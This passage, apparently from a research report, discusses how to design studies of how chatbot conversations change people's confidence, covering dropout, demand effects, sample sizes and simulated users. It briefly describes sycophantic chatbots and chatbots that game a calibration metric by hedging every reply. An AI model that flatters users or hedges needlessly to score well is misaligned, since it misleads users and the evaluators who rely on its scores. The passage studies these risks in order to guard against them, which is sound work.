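Asking people how confident they are may change how they answer. In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who worked without AI and weren't paid for accuracy suspended judgment on only 17% of questions when they had to rate their confidence after each one. The rates were 36% and 44% in the two earlier experiments and 32% in the next, none of which asked for confidence ratings. Each experiment had different participants, so it's unclear whether the ratings caused the drop.

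The difference matters because people with AI hardly ever suspended judgment in any of the experiments. Without payment, the apparent effect of AI was therefore 16 percentage points in the experiment with ratings and 30 points in the next one. To measure directly how asking about confidence changes the answers, the team could ask a random half of each group to rate their confidence and give the other half the same questions without the rating. The team could also have some people skip the questions before the chat, in case answering them affects how people use the chatbot.

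People who drop out can distort the comparison between groups. In Batista and Griffiths' rule-discovery experiment, 1.8% of people who saw confirming examples gave no final confidence rating, compared with 16.1% of those who saw random examples. Random examples contradicted many people's guesses, so those who left may have been the most discouraged.

Dropout can't explain the main result. Confidence fell by an average of 56.8 points among people who stayed in the random group, and the average fall would still have been about 48 points if everyone who left had no change in confidence. But dropout on that scale could create or hide a small effect. If 16.1% of a group leave, and their confidence would have changed by 30 points more than that of the people who stayed, the group's average will be wrong by almost 5 points.

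Some people in that experiment left after giving their final guess but before rating it. Putting the answer and the rating on one screen would prevent this. The team should also report how much the results could change under different assumptions about the people who left.

Participants may guess what the researchers expect and adjust their answers to fit, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who answers the same questions about congestion charges before and after talking to a chatbot can easily tell that the study is testing whether they changed their mind. *The Hidden Puppet Master* began with distractor questions to make its purpose less obvious, and afterwards asked people to describe in their own words what had influenced them. The follow-up and the petition also help, because people have less reason to please a researcher weeks later or when their name will appear in public.

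The ends of a scale limit how far ratings can move. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) measured how advice changed people's confidence in a judgment. The change could range from −10 (from full confidence in one answer to full confidence in the other) to +4 (from the lowest to the highest confidence in the same answer). On such a scale, disagreement can look more powerful than agreement because ratings have more room to fall. The team should test its questions beforehand and drop those on which most people are already certain.

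Online studies also attract automated respondents, which could become more common as AI improves. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) included a hidden instruction to catch them, along with two ordinary attention checks. The hidden instruction flagged only three records, but that was in July 2024.

### How many people to recruit

The number of participants depends on how much confidence varies from person to person and on the smallest difference worth detecting. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

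people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). Among people who used the default chatbot in the rule-discovery experiment, the change in confidence had a standard deviation of 22.7 points. Detecting a difference of 5 points would therefore take about 323 people per group, or 969 across the three groups. If 16% dropped out, the team would need to recruit about 385 per group.

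These figures could be too low. In the group that saw contradicting examples, the standard deviation was 35.9, which would raise the requirement to about 808 people per group. Halving the difference to 2.5 points would quadruple the requirement. Conlon and Schwardmann found that chatting raised certainty by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations, and detecting effects of that size would take about 610 to 930 people per group.

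The two-sided test needs enough people on each side to show that both sides became surer. With the original figures, that is 323 people per side, or 646 per group.

Averaging each person's answers over many claims reduces random variation, so a study might need fewer people. But adding people can't make up for having too few claims, because a chatbot may give well-informed answers about one claim and uninformed answers about another. A study with thousands of people and six claims could measure the effects for those six precisely and still be a poor guide to the topic as a whole.

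### Objections to measuring confidence

Measuring confidence need not penalise chatbots for teaching people, because none of the five harm criteria counts greater confidence as a harm in itself. Becoming more confident is often rational. Augenblick and Rabin's work supports this, since Bayesians who learn something must on average become more certain. If accuracy improves enough to justify the added confidence, the Brier score will improve too.

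A student who has prepared well for an exam may ask a chatbot for reassurance, not for a more accurate estimate of their chances. Reassurance might even improve the student's calibration if they were underrating themselves. In other cases, people may reasonably accept some overconfidence for the sake of comfort, so an evaluation of epistemic harm shouldn't be the only basis for deciding how a chatbot behaves.

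Users may not always want more validation, however. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic, people were slightly less willing to use it again for a later decision, although this result was only marginally significant. Flattery and validation did not seem to make critical information easier to accept. The study's tasks were mostly about money, policy and predictions, so these results may not apply to someone who is frightened or grieving.

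Training chatbots to do well on this evaluation might make them hedge everything. The cautious AI in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* improved people's calibration, but it did not clearly improve their discrimination more than the other versions did. A chatbot could get a similar result by adding "but nobody can be sure" to every reply. In the ten-answer example, lowering confidence from 90% back to 60% would improve the Brier score without teaching the person anything.

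The harm criteria provide some protection, since needless hedging would also lower people's credence in true claims they had good reason to believe. The same paper describes a further check, in which researchers fit a curve that converts each person's stated probabilities into well-calibrated ones, separately for the answers before and after the AI conversation. This cancels out any general shift towards caution. If the corrected answers are no more informative after the conversation than before, people have only become more cautious. Developers could also keep some topics out of training and use them only for testing.

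Recruiting hundreds of people for every new model is slow and expensive, so developers may prefer to simulate users with language models. To test how well this works, Pohl and colleagues asked 391 people in the UK for their stance on three topics, including weight-loss drugs and penalty shootouts in football. They read three Reddit comments about each topic and gave their stance again. Six language models then simulated each participant from a description of their background and personality.

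None of the models could reproduce people's initial stances from these descriptions. When the researchers supplied the real initial stances, five of the six models showed no overall bias in their final stances, but the simulated changes still differed from the real ones. People often kept exactly the same stance, and those who changed it tended to change it a lot. The models changed stance more often and by smaller amounts, and they generally gave too many neutral answers.

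An evaluation that relies on simulated users of this kind could miss the people it most needs to find, such as a small minority who become far more certain after one conversation. Pohl and colleagues measured only stance, so their study can't show whether models simulate changes in confidence any better. Developers could still use simulated users to choose between early versions of a chatbot, as long as they test the final version on people.
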